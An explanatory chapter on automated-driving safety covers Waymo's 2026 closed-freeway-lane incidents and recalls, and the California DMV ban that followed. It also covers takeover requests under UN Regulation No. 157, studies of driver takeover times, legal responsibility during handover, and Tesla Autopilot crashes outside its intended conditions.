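Testers cannot list every situation either. Carmakers often use classification trees, which divide the possible inputs into classes so that testers can cover them systematically. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a domain's complexity calls for more general methods, and proposes a probabilistic one. For our truck, probabilities could show that low sun on a wet road is common in November and deserves more tests than it would get as one entry in a long list of combinations.

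One reply to the objection is to measure the model's uncertainty. Developers might train five versions of the model that detects lane closures and have the truck slow down when they disagree. They can also measure how much a new image differs from the training images. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines uncertainty measures with the operational design domain and an analysis of what causes the risk. Measuring uncertainty is attractive because a difficult scene and a dirty camera may both raise it, even if nobody listed them as conditions.

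But a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. If none of the five versions' training data included the local style of barrier, all five may classify the lane as open. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of safety unless developers have shown that uncertainty rises in the cases where the model fails.

Safety margins don't depend on the model's confidence. If tests show that the truck drives reliably down to a visibility of 220 metres, its makers can set the limit at 300 metres. The truck is then available somewhat less often, but the margin protects against measurement errors and against the truck performing somewhat worse than in the tests. A margin helps only with conditions that vary along a scale, such as visibility. Another 80 metres of visibility does little good if the model does not recognise the barrier.

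Developers can also use data from the road to correct the domain. After Waymo's robotaxis drove into flooded streets, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. Developers can discover combinations of conditions that nobody predicted this way, but often only after vehicles have exposed people to the danger. They must then work out which condition caused the problem, which can be difficult, as Waymo found on freeways (motorways).

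### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures.

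Despite those measures, on 18 May seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off an adjacent lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles whose systems could drive on freeways without a person.

According to the report, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. For instance, a car might have detected the cones but driven between them to avoid something it rated as more dangerous. The report does not give the number of entries, out of the seven, that had each cause.

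A robotaxi recall can be a software update that the company installs itself. Waymo began installing this one on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance staff do more if a car entered one.

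Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 29 July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as beginning, which suggests that Waymo restored the service gradually.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active closure on US Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) also covers this incident, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

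The next day, a robotaxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more robotaxis entered lanes marked as closed with cones.

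California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applied to the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing.

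The department could do this without shutting down the whole service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) had announced stronger enforcement rules in April. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the rules let the department limit a company's locations, speed and fleet size, or the weather its vehicles may drive in, when public safety requires it.

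The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, and so did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

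Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished the software update for the intersections. According to Rivers, the freeway recall covered 4,488 vehicles using the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system, whereas the June recall had covered only the fifth.

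ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must give the department enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return to California's freeways. The department has published no timeline or numerical target. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was keeping its robotaxis off freeways while it continued to work on a permanent fix.

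Waymo says that none of the eleven closed-lane events behind the November recall caused a collision or injury, but eleven events are too few to show that entering a closed lane is nearly harmless. Even if each entry had a 20 percent chance of causing a collision, the chance of eleven entries without one would be about 9 percent (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09).

### Missed exits or failures inside the approved domain

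Whether the robotaxis left their domain depends on how Waymo and the department defined it. If the domain excluded active construction zones, the cars left it without responding properly. If it included freeways with roadworks, staying out of the closed lanes was part of the ordinary driving task, which the cars performed badly.

The public record does not establish whether a coned-off lane within an approved area counts as inside the domain. A map on file with the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, shows the Northern California domain that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025, but the map only outlines an area.

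The second interpretation seems more likely for most of these events. Any licensed driver has to keep out of closed lanes, and roadworks are so common on freeways that a robotaxi whose domain ended wherever they appeared would often have to stop or leave the road. In its June update, Waymo also tried to make the cars drive better around construction zones, which it would have had little reason to do if it had meant to avoid those roads entirely.

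Once a car was in the closed lane, however, it was among workers and machinery, conditions its designers presumably never meant it to drive through at speed. So an error inside the domain can cause a vehicle to leave it. The traffic break on Interstate 280 is similar, because police had changed how everyone on that stretch was supposed to drive without changing the road.

The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the cars failed to recognise that they were leaving the domain, Waymo could improve the monitor, get better closure data or keep the cars further from roadworks. If they drove badly inside the domain, Waymo's evidence for driverless freeway service was inadequate. Waymo would then have to improve how the cars choose between hazards or remove freeways from the domain, as it has done for now.

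Whether active construction zones were inside the domain also matters for the certification that California requires. If they were outside it, repeated entries would cast doubt on the assurance that the cars cannot drive themselves there, and if they were inside it, on the claim that the cars were safe to drive there. The department's conditions cover both cases by requiring Waymo to show that its cars can detect construction zones and respond to them safely.

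A monitor that uses the same cameras and models as the driving software offers little protection in a case like this. If the model doesn't recognise the cones, the car keeps driving and the monitor raises no alarm. Closure data from road authorities provide an independent check and could have been especially useful in Phoenix, where the construction was planned. They are less helpful when a crew moves its cones during the night or starts work early.

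Our truck has the same weakness, because it can follow its rule against unmapped roadworks only if it recognises them on the road. A ban like California's would also harm its operator far more than Waymo, which can still carry passengers on city streets. A truck whose domain is one motorway would have nowhere left to drive.

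## Handing control back to a person in the vehicle

A vehicle that reaches the edge of its operational design domain does not have to stop if someone at the wheel can take over. At Level 3, that person may have been answering email and has only seconds to get ready after the takeover request. This section uses a commuter in a Level 3 car as its example because our truck's cab is empty.

### A takeover second by second

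The commuter is reading when the car, travelling at 100 km/h, detects a crash blocking its lane 7 seconds ahead, or about 194 metres. The timings below are invented and assume a driver who reacts fairly well.

| Time after the request | What the commuter does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hears the warning | 0 m |
| 1 s | Looks up at the road | 28 m |
| 2 s | Puts both hands on the wheel | 56 m |
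| 4 s | Understands that the lane is blocked and the lane to the left is free | 111 m |
| 4.5 s | Starts to steer left | 125 m |
| 7 s | Passes the crash, if the car is out of the lane by now | 194 m |
| Later | Straightens up, checks the mirrors and settles into normal driving | |

Two seconds after the request, the commuter has both hands on the wheel but does not yet know what is wrong. A driver who acts at this point might swerve into the path of an overtaking car. The commuter needs another two seconds to understand the scene, which leaves 2.5 seconds and 69 metres for the lane change.

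Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, which is 4.5 seconds here. The *time budget* is the 7 seconds that the car gave the commuter. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, call the remaining 2.5 seconds the *takeover buffer*. The part the driver needs for the evasive manoeuvre is the safety buffer, and the rest is the comfort buffer. If the lane change takes 2 seconds, the commuter's comfort buffer is half a second.

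*Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time. If the system switches off completely when the driver first touches the wheel, the driver covers nearly all of that distance without its help.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

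*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), under which Germany approved Drive Pilot, sets detailed rules for this kind of handover. It covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, provided that a car approved for more than 60 km/h can change lanes when it has to stop by itself.

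The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. When the car must issue one depends on the reason. For a *planned event*, which is one known in advance, such as the commuter's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds it must normally give the driver. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation aims for in such a stop, takes another 163 metres (36.1² ÷ 8). The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit.

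An *unplanned event* might be roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the request to take over as soon as it detects such an event or a fault in the system.

The hazard may be less than 10 seconds away when the system issues the request. If the car detects a fallen load 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h, it will reach the load in about 4 seconds. The system must handle this itself, because the regulation requires it to keep operating after the request and to be able to stop for a blocked lane from its maximum operating speed. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in about 127 metres, possibly before the commuter has found the cause of the noise.

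Amnon Shashua, chief executive of Mobileye, which develops driver assistance technology, thought braking was not enough. According to SemiWiki, he called such systems "failure by design" because their domain did not provide for evasive manoeuvres. He worried that a car ahead might swerve around an obstacle at the last moment and leave the automated car too little room to stop. The 2023 version of the regulation lets a suitably equipped car cross into another lane in an emergency if that is at least as safe as braking, but it does not require every car to be able to do this.

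The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds, it must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. Any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, such as watching a film, must switch off as soon as the request begins, but a phone in the driver's hand stays on.

To switch the system off, the driver must hold the wheel, not just touch it, and the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The car may weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision. Once the driver has control, the car must not switch automatically to a mode that continues to steer or control speed. It may gradually reduce its steering corrections,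 and emergency braking stays on.

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car waits at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop, unless it has a severe failure. After the stop, the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

The car must also check throughout the trip that a driver is available. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also needs at least two separate signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't detect them, it must warn the driver at once and issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

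These limits allow a car to travel a long way while its driver sleeps. If the commuter falls asleep just after the car has detected two signs of availability, the car could take 30 seconds to notice, warn for 15 and wait another 10 after the takeover request. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds before it began to stop. This need not be dangerous, because the system is still driving, but nobody is available to take over during that time if the system has a failure it cannot manage.

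### The 2026 UN rules and China's standard

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 cover many more kinds of automated driving than lane keeping on motorways. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle software, the rules separate features that need a *fallback user*, who must resume driving when asked, from features that do not. The system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds.

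The details of the handover are still in dispute. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They objected that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. A chime telling our commuter that the motorway ends in two minutes could be either an early notice or the start of the handover. They want the chime to count only as notice, so that a manufacturer can prepare the driver without starting the handover too soon.

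| | Regulation No. 157 | Amendments proposed to the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Visual, plus sound or vibration; stronger within 4 seconds | Visual, plus sound or vibration; stronger if the person does not re-engage within an expected time |
| Evidence that the person is ready | Holds the wheel and looks at the road or mirrors, or turns the head towards the driving task | Can physically operate the controls, looks at relevant areas and has responded appropriately |
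| Transfer | Complete once the driver takes over, though steering corrections may fade out | Gradual, and the system may increase its control again if the vehicle becomes unsafe |
| No response | Stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request | Stop when the time available for the transition runs out |

The time in the right-hand column depends on the situation. This suits a regulation that covers both town shuttles and cars on motorways, but the manufacturer has to show how many seconds are enough. Another proposed amendment would require a system that depends on a fallback user to stop the vehicle itself if there is too little time for a safe transfer. Otherwise, the system might hand over control in an emergency to someone who had been reading a moment earlier.

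The working group had not settled how these stops should differ between systems with and without a fallback user. In April 2026, its experts recommended removing an explanation of the difference from the draft guidance rather than speculating, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

China based its mandatory standard on the draft global regulation, so its handover rules probably follow the same outline of a request, a check of the driver and a stop. But a car that meets the UN timing requirements would not automatically meet China's.

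### How long drivers take

A takeover request 10 seconds before the stop gives the average driver in an experiment ample time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. But the 520 results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 715 metres in the slowest of these times. Individual drivers must vary even more, because each result is an average for a group of drivers.

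For a carmaker, the slowest drivers' response times matter more than the average. Suppose 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request per working day, and one driver in 100 needs more than 10 seconds to take over. About 1,000 cars would begin to stop on motorways each working day, even if the average driver took over in less than 3 seconds.

The meta-analysis also found that drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. Practice in a simulator may therefore make drivers look quicker than they would be after months without a takeover request.

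*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no urgency. In a simulator at 70 miles per hour, 26 people took over at their own pace, both with and without a magazine to read. Without the magazine, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they were slower on average when they had been reading. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Because nobody was in danger, the study does not show that the slowest driver would have taken that long in an emergency. It is better evidence about planned events such as a motorway exit, and it suggests that the car should give notice well over 10 seconds in advance.

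Takeovers on real roads can look much faster. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, with times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter who is allowed to read would take over.

#### Three traffic densities and three tasks

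Liang and colleagues tested 57 people in a fixed simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and was asked to take over 7 seconds before reaching a crash in their lane, which they had to pass by changing lanes. Each person made nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. A blue box moved around a screen, and participants pressed a button when its position matched the current target or its position one or two steps earlier, depending on the version.

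Nobody crashed in the 513 takeovers, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, had less time to spare before a collision and felt less safe. The memory task also reduced that time, but had no statistically significant effect on how hard drivers braked or steered. A car that monitored only its driver would not account for traffic, which caused much of the difficulty in these takeovers.

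Performance was best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after their first action. In a 7-second budget, that means acting within 1 or 2 seconds. Most participants wanted more time, and the slower ones wanted more than the quick ones. A line through the medians gives

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

so a driver with a takeover time of 2 seconds would want about 7.9 seconds, and one with 5 seconds would want about 10.4. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. In their data, this matched people's preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13 percent smaller.

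The experiment does not establish that a longer buffer causes better driving. Every request came 7 seconds ahead, so only drivers who responded quickly had long buffers, and they may have been better drivers anyway. A test would have to randomly assign extra time to some slow drivers and see whether they then drove as well as the fast ones. Participants also never experienced the adaptive budgets. The proposed rule has a jump, so a driver predicted to need 3 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one predicted to need 3.1 would get only 8.4.

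#### A pedestrian or a crash ahead

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared two hazards, a pedestrian and a stationary crash. Each participant faced both in a simulator while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or working on a memory task. The researchers recorded the car's movements and participants' heart rate, skin conductance and activity in the front of the brain, and asked them how demanding they found the drive.

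The type of hazard affected the takeover most. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to a crashed car than to a pedestrian, for whom their manoeuvres were longer and more variable. With a pedestrian, the driver also has to predict whether the person will stop, turn back or keep walking, whereas a crashed car stays where it is.

The other tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car, but reading may still be harmful during a Level 3 trip. Unlike conversation, it takes the eyes off the road. Azimi and colleagues studied semi-automated driving, in which people have to monitor the system throughout, so their findings may not apply to Level 3. Their result still suggests that one standard warning time cannot suit every hazard, even for the same driver.

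#### What a simulator cannot show

Participants in a simulator know a crash cannot kill them, and they usually know the experiment is about taking over. In the Delft study, the request to take over came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and participants had practised for ten minutes. The commuter might have had an hour of uneventful driving that morning and no request since the spring. Liang and colleagues cite another experiment in which tired drivers with 5 seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones.

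Experiments of this size cannot measure rare failures either. Even if the 513 takeovers had all been independent, the lack of crashes would be compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 170, or almost 6,000 crashes per million takeovers. The evidence is weaker than that because each person contributed nine takeovers, so they were not independent.

The Delft task demanded more of drivers than Regulation No. 157 does in one respect, because participants had to avoid the crash themselves. A car that meets the regulation should stop for the blocked lane if the driver does nothing. The simulator results therefore describe how well people drive when they take over. If the car's own braking works, the results overstate the danger to a driver who is slow to respond.

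### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial plants and other automated processes. Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they automate only what they know how to and leave the rest to people. The operator must then take over when something unusual happens, which is often the most difficult part of the task.

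She argued that automation also makes the operator worse at that job. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand also knows its present state and what it is likely to do next. Someone who has just taken over has to work this out, and an emergency may leave no time for it. The better the automation, the less practice the operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

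The commuter is in a similar position, because the system drives in light rain and hands over in heavy rain. If the commuter uses it whenever possible, most of their motorway driving practice comes in conditions that the makers found too hard to include. When the makers widen the domain, the system takes over the easier of these conditions first. Requests for the driver to take over become rarer, so the next one is likely to be both harder and less familiar.

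But rarer requests also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose the commuter uses the system for 110 hours a year and gets an unplanned request every hour. An improved system cuts this to one every 200 hours, or roughly one every two years. Even if lack of practice makes each takeover ten times as dangerous, the yearly risk from takeovers falls by 95 percent (110 against 0.55 × 10 = 5.5). If Bainbridge's argument is right, each remaining takeover is more likely to go badly, but that does not necessarily make the improved system more dangerous overall.

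The argument also applies less well to a Level 3 traffic-jam system, because its users still drive most of their miles themselves, and leaving the motorway at the usual exit is neither rare nor hard. It applies most strongly to a system that does nearly all of somebody's driving and hands over only in sudden bad weather or unusual roadworks. Airlines can require pilots to practise rare, difficult events in simulators, but few private motorists would accept that.

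### Longer warnings, monitoring and staged handover

Handovers for planned events are the easiest to improve. The location of the commuter's exit is known in advance, so the car could give notice two minutes ahead and issue the formal request later. For unplanned events, the warning time depends on how far ahead the car can detect the problem. A 20-second warning at 130 km/h would require the car to detect the problem more than 700 metres ahead, unless a road authority or another vehicle supplied the information.

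A car can also gain time by slowing down, which Regulation No. 157 permits during a transition. A car that stays at 130 km/h reaches a problem 361 metres away in 10 seconds. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 80 km/h, it takes about 14 seconds. The extra time has to be weighed against the danger of slowing by 50 km/h in fast traffic.

Earlier warning does not always leave a driver better prepared to take over. Liang and colleagues report that people may treat very early requests as false alarms. In one experiment they cite on two-stage warnings, participants preferred 7 seconds between the stages, and at 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Another experiment found that dense traffic led to abrupt driving whether drivers had 7 or 10 seconds to take over.

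Driver monitoring can detect whether the commuter is in the seat, awake and looking ahead, but it is much harder to tell whether they have understood what is there. Someone may look straight at a row of cones while thinking about an email. The proposal to require an appropriate response as well as a suitable gaze is therefore an improvement, although keeping the car in its lane for a second would be weak evidence that the driver had noticed a pedestrian.

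In a staged handover, the system gives up control gradually. It might keep steering lightly while the driver takes over the speed, then stop steering as the driver's steering becomes steady. This addresses the driver's clumsy steering in the first seconds of a takeover. The danger is that the driver may think the car is still doing something it has stopped doing.

Alain Kornhauser, a Princeton professor quoted by SemiWiki, doubts that the average driver will study or understand a system's operational design domain. A driver who does not know when the system works is unlikely to keep track of several stages of partial control, especially under pressure. Any staged handover should therefore work even if the driver misunderstands it. For example, the system could resume control when the driver lets the car drift.

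Germany and the United Kingdom proposed in December 2025 that an automated system should be able to fall back to driver assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Regulation No. 157 forbids this change from happening automatically. The fallback would give the driver help with steering and speed after the handover, but would also require continuous supervision from someone who had been free to look away moments earlier. The UN working group has listed transitions between automated driving and driver assistance for the second phase.

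The remaining option is to stop depending on the person for safety, as Level 4 does. The driver's response then affects only convenience, since a commuter who does not take over ends up stopped on the hard shoulder instead of getting to work. Regulation No. 157 goes a long way towards this by requiring the vehicle to stop when nobody responds. It still falls short of Level 4 because, under the regulation, a system that has failed severely may no longer be able to meet the requirements and should try to return control to the driver.

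Having the car stop itself is the most convincing of the replies, because it is the only one that still works when the driver is asleep. It also costs the most, since the car needs backup brakes, steering and sensors good enough to finish the manoeuvre after a failure. The other measures are still worth having, because a driver who takes over smoothly keeps the car from becoming a stationary obstacle to the traffic behind.

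### Legal responsibility during the handover

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, responsibility depends on whether an authorised system is driving at the time. While it is, the person at the wheel is the *user-in-charge*, who is not criminally responsible for the way the car drives but still has other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to drive. The company behind the system, the *authorised self-driving entity*, answers to the regulator for how the car behaves.

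The Act also sets conditions for takeover requests, which both it and the UN call transition demands. The user must be able to perceive the request and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout this *transition period*, and it must deal safely with a user who fails to take over.

Suppose the commuter's car gives a transition period of 10 seconds. If the car drifts into another vehicle after 4 seconds, while the system is still in control, the commuter has immunity for how the system was driving. If the commuter takes over after 6 seconds and causes a crash a second later, ordinary driving law applies. If the commuter sleeps through the request, the immunity ends after 10 seconds, even though the system is still bringing the car to a stop.

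A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the commuter to use all 10 seconds, since taking over early means giving up immunity early. This could also be safer if the commuter spends the time looking around, but it would be bad advice if the scene is already clear and an early, gentle lane change would avoid a stop. A court should also be careful with a crash one second after a handover because, as the experiments show, a driver who is legally responsible and has firm hands on the wheel can still be working out what is happening.

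The FIA, which represents motoring clubs around the world, takes a stricter line in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, arguing that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. The British rule departs from this when the transition period runs out and nobody has taken over. The argument for the British rule is that a user who agreed to stay available should not escape all consequences by going to sleep. But a person may also fail to respond because of a sudden illness or a poorly designed warning, and cannot influence how the car stops.

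Compensation for victims works differently. Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. If the commuter was driving, the claim falls under ordinary motor insurance. The same insurer usually covers both cases, so an injured person does not have to wait for the commuter and the carmaker to settle their dispute.

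Prosecutors and insurers need to know who was driving when the car crashed. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to store data on interactions between the system and the driver. These data should show when the request to take over began and when the driver took control, but they cannot show when the driver understood the scene. The British government planned to bring its full scheme for automated vehicles into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to decide how much leeway to give a driver in the first seconds after taking over.

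## Driver assistance used outside its intended conditions

With driver assistance (Level 2), the driver supervises throughout and so remains responsible. The system does not have to enforce its own limits, so a manufacturer can treat the operational design domain as advice, stating in the owner's manual that the system is for motorways but doing nothing to prevent its use elsewhere.

If our commuter uses such a system on a country road, the car may steer as smoothly as it does on the motorway until a tractor pulls out of a side turning.

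### Ways to enforce the domain

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but not impose them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford limits BlueCruise, its driver assistance system. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel only in "Blue Zones", motorways that Ford's map supplier has surveyed in detail and whose lanes and curves meet set criteria. BlueCruise also won't start unless the car detects lane markings on both sides and the driver is looking ahead.

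| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Map-based limit | The system works only on listed roads | A hazard on a listed road, such as a stopped car |
| Refusal to engage | The system needs certain conditions, such as visible lane markings | Unsuitable roads that have good markings |
| Driver monitoring | A camera or a sensor in the steering wheel checks for attention | A driver who satisfies the sensor without watching the road |
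| Forced slowing and lockout | The car slows down if the driver ignores warnings, and may block further use | Anything that happens before the warnings run out |

Only the map and a lockout that prevents engagement restrict the system to its operational design domain. Driver monitoring and forced slowing are checks on the driver, who is supposed to keep the system within that domain.

Ford limits only hands-free driving to the roads on its map. With their hands on the wheel, drivers can use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable markings, at up to 113 miles per hour, a speed the NTSB calls "clearly excessive". If a driver accelerates past 80 miles per hour in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-on mode and keeps steering.

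Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to use a strict map limit. Interstates carried 26 percent of the miles Americans drove in 2021, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024). A system that worked only on interstates would be available for about a quarter of an average driver's miles, though the manufacturer could add other motorways.

### Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic

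On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. During the 37 minutes of the trip that Autopilot was on, the steering wheel sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. A light grip might not have registered, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that he was relying too much on the automation and did not react to the truck.

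The crossing traffic was outside Autopilot's intended conditions. Tesla recommended the system for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, but the car did not prevent drivers from using it elsewhere. Drivers could use it at up to 90 miles per hour on some roads, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017).

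In 2017, the NTSB asked six carmakers to add safeguards that would prevent drivers from using their systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, Tesla shortened the time before a hands-off warning and based the timing partly on the type of road. Drivers on an unsuitable road might get a warning sooner, but they could still use Autopilot there.

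A very similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 miles per hour on US 441 when a truck crossed in front of it, and neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, according to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*. The driver, who had not been paying attention, died. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to its intended conditions among the contributing causes.

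In both crashes the truck driver failed to give way, and a map limit in the Tesla would not have prevented that. But it would have left the car's driver to steer, and few people ignore the road for most of 37 minutes while steering.

### The Benavides verdict

Eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The road had intersections, so it was again outside the conditions Tesla recommended.

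In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury also found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible, as Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses. Tesla had argued that he was solely to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the car's speed control.

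Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeal court to reject what they saw as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features. A map-based limit could well be one such feature. The appeal was still pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed.

One verdict does not oblige any manufacturer to prevent use of its system outside the operational design domain, but if it is upheld on appeal, it will make stating the limit only in the manual much more expensive.

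### The 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been on. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path in 211 of them, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 cases where investigators could measure this.

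At 70 miles per hour, a car covers 156 metres in five seconds, while a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 117 metres. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided many of these crashes. In 82 percent of the incidents where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though the drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for attention.

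Another 145 crashes involved a loss of grip, for example on wet roads. The problem in these crashes was the condition of the road surface, which a map of permitted roads would not have covered.

These numbers cannot show how often Autopilot crashes, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report. NHTSA relied instead on how the crashes happened and on a comparison with other makes. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that can be used in so many places.

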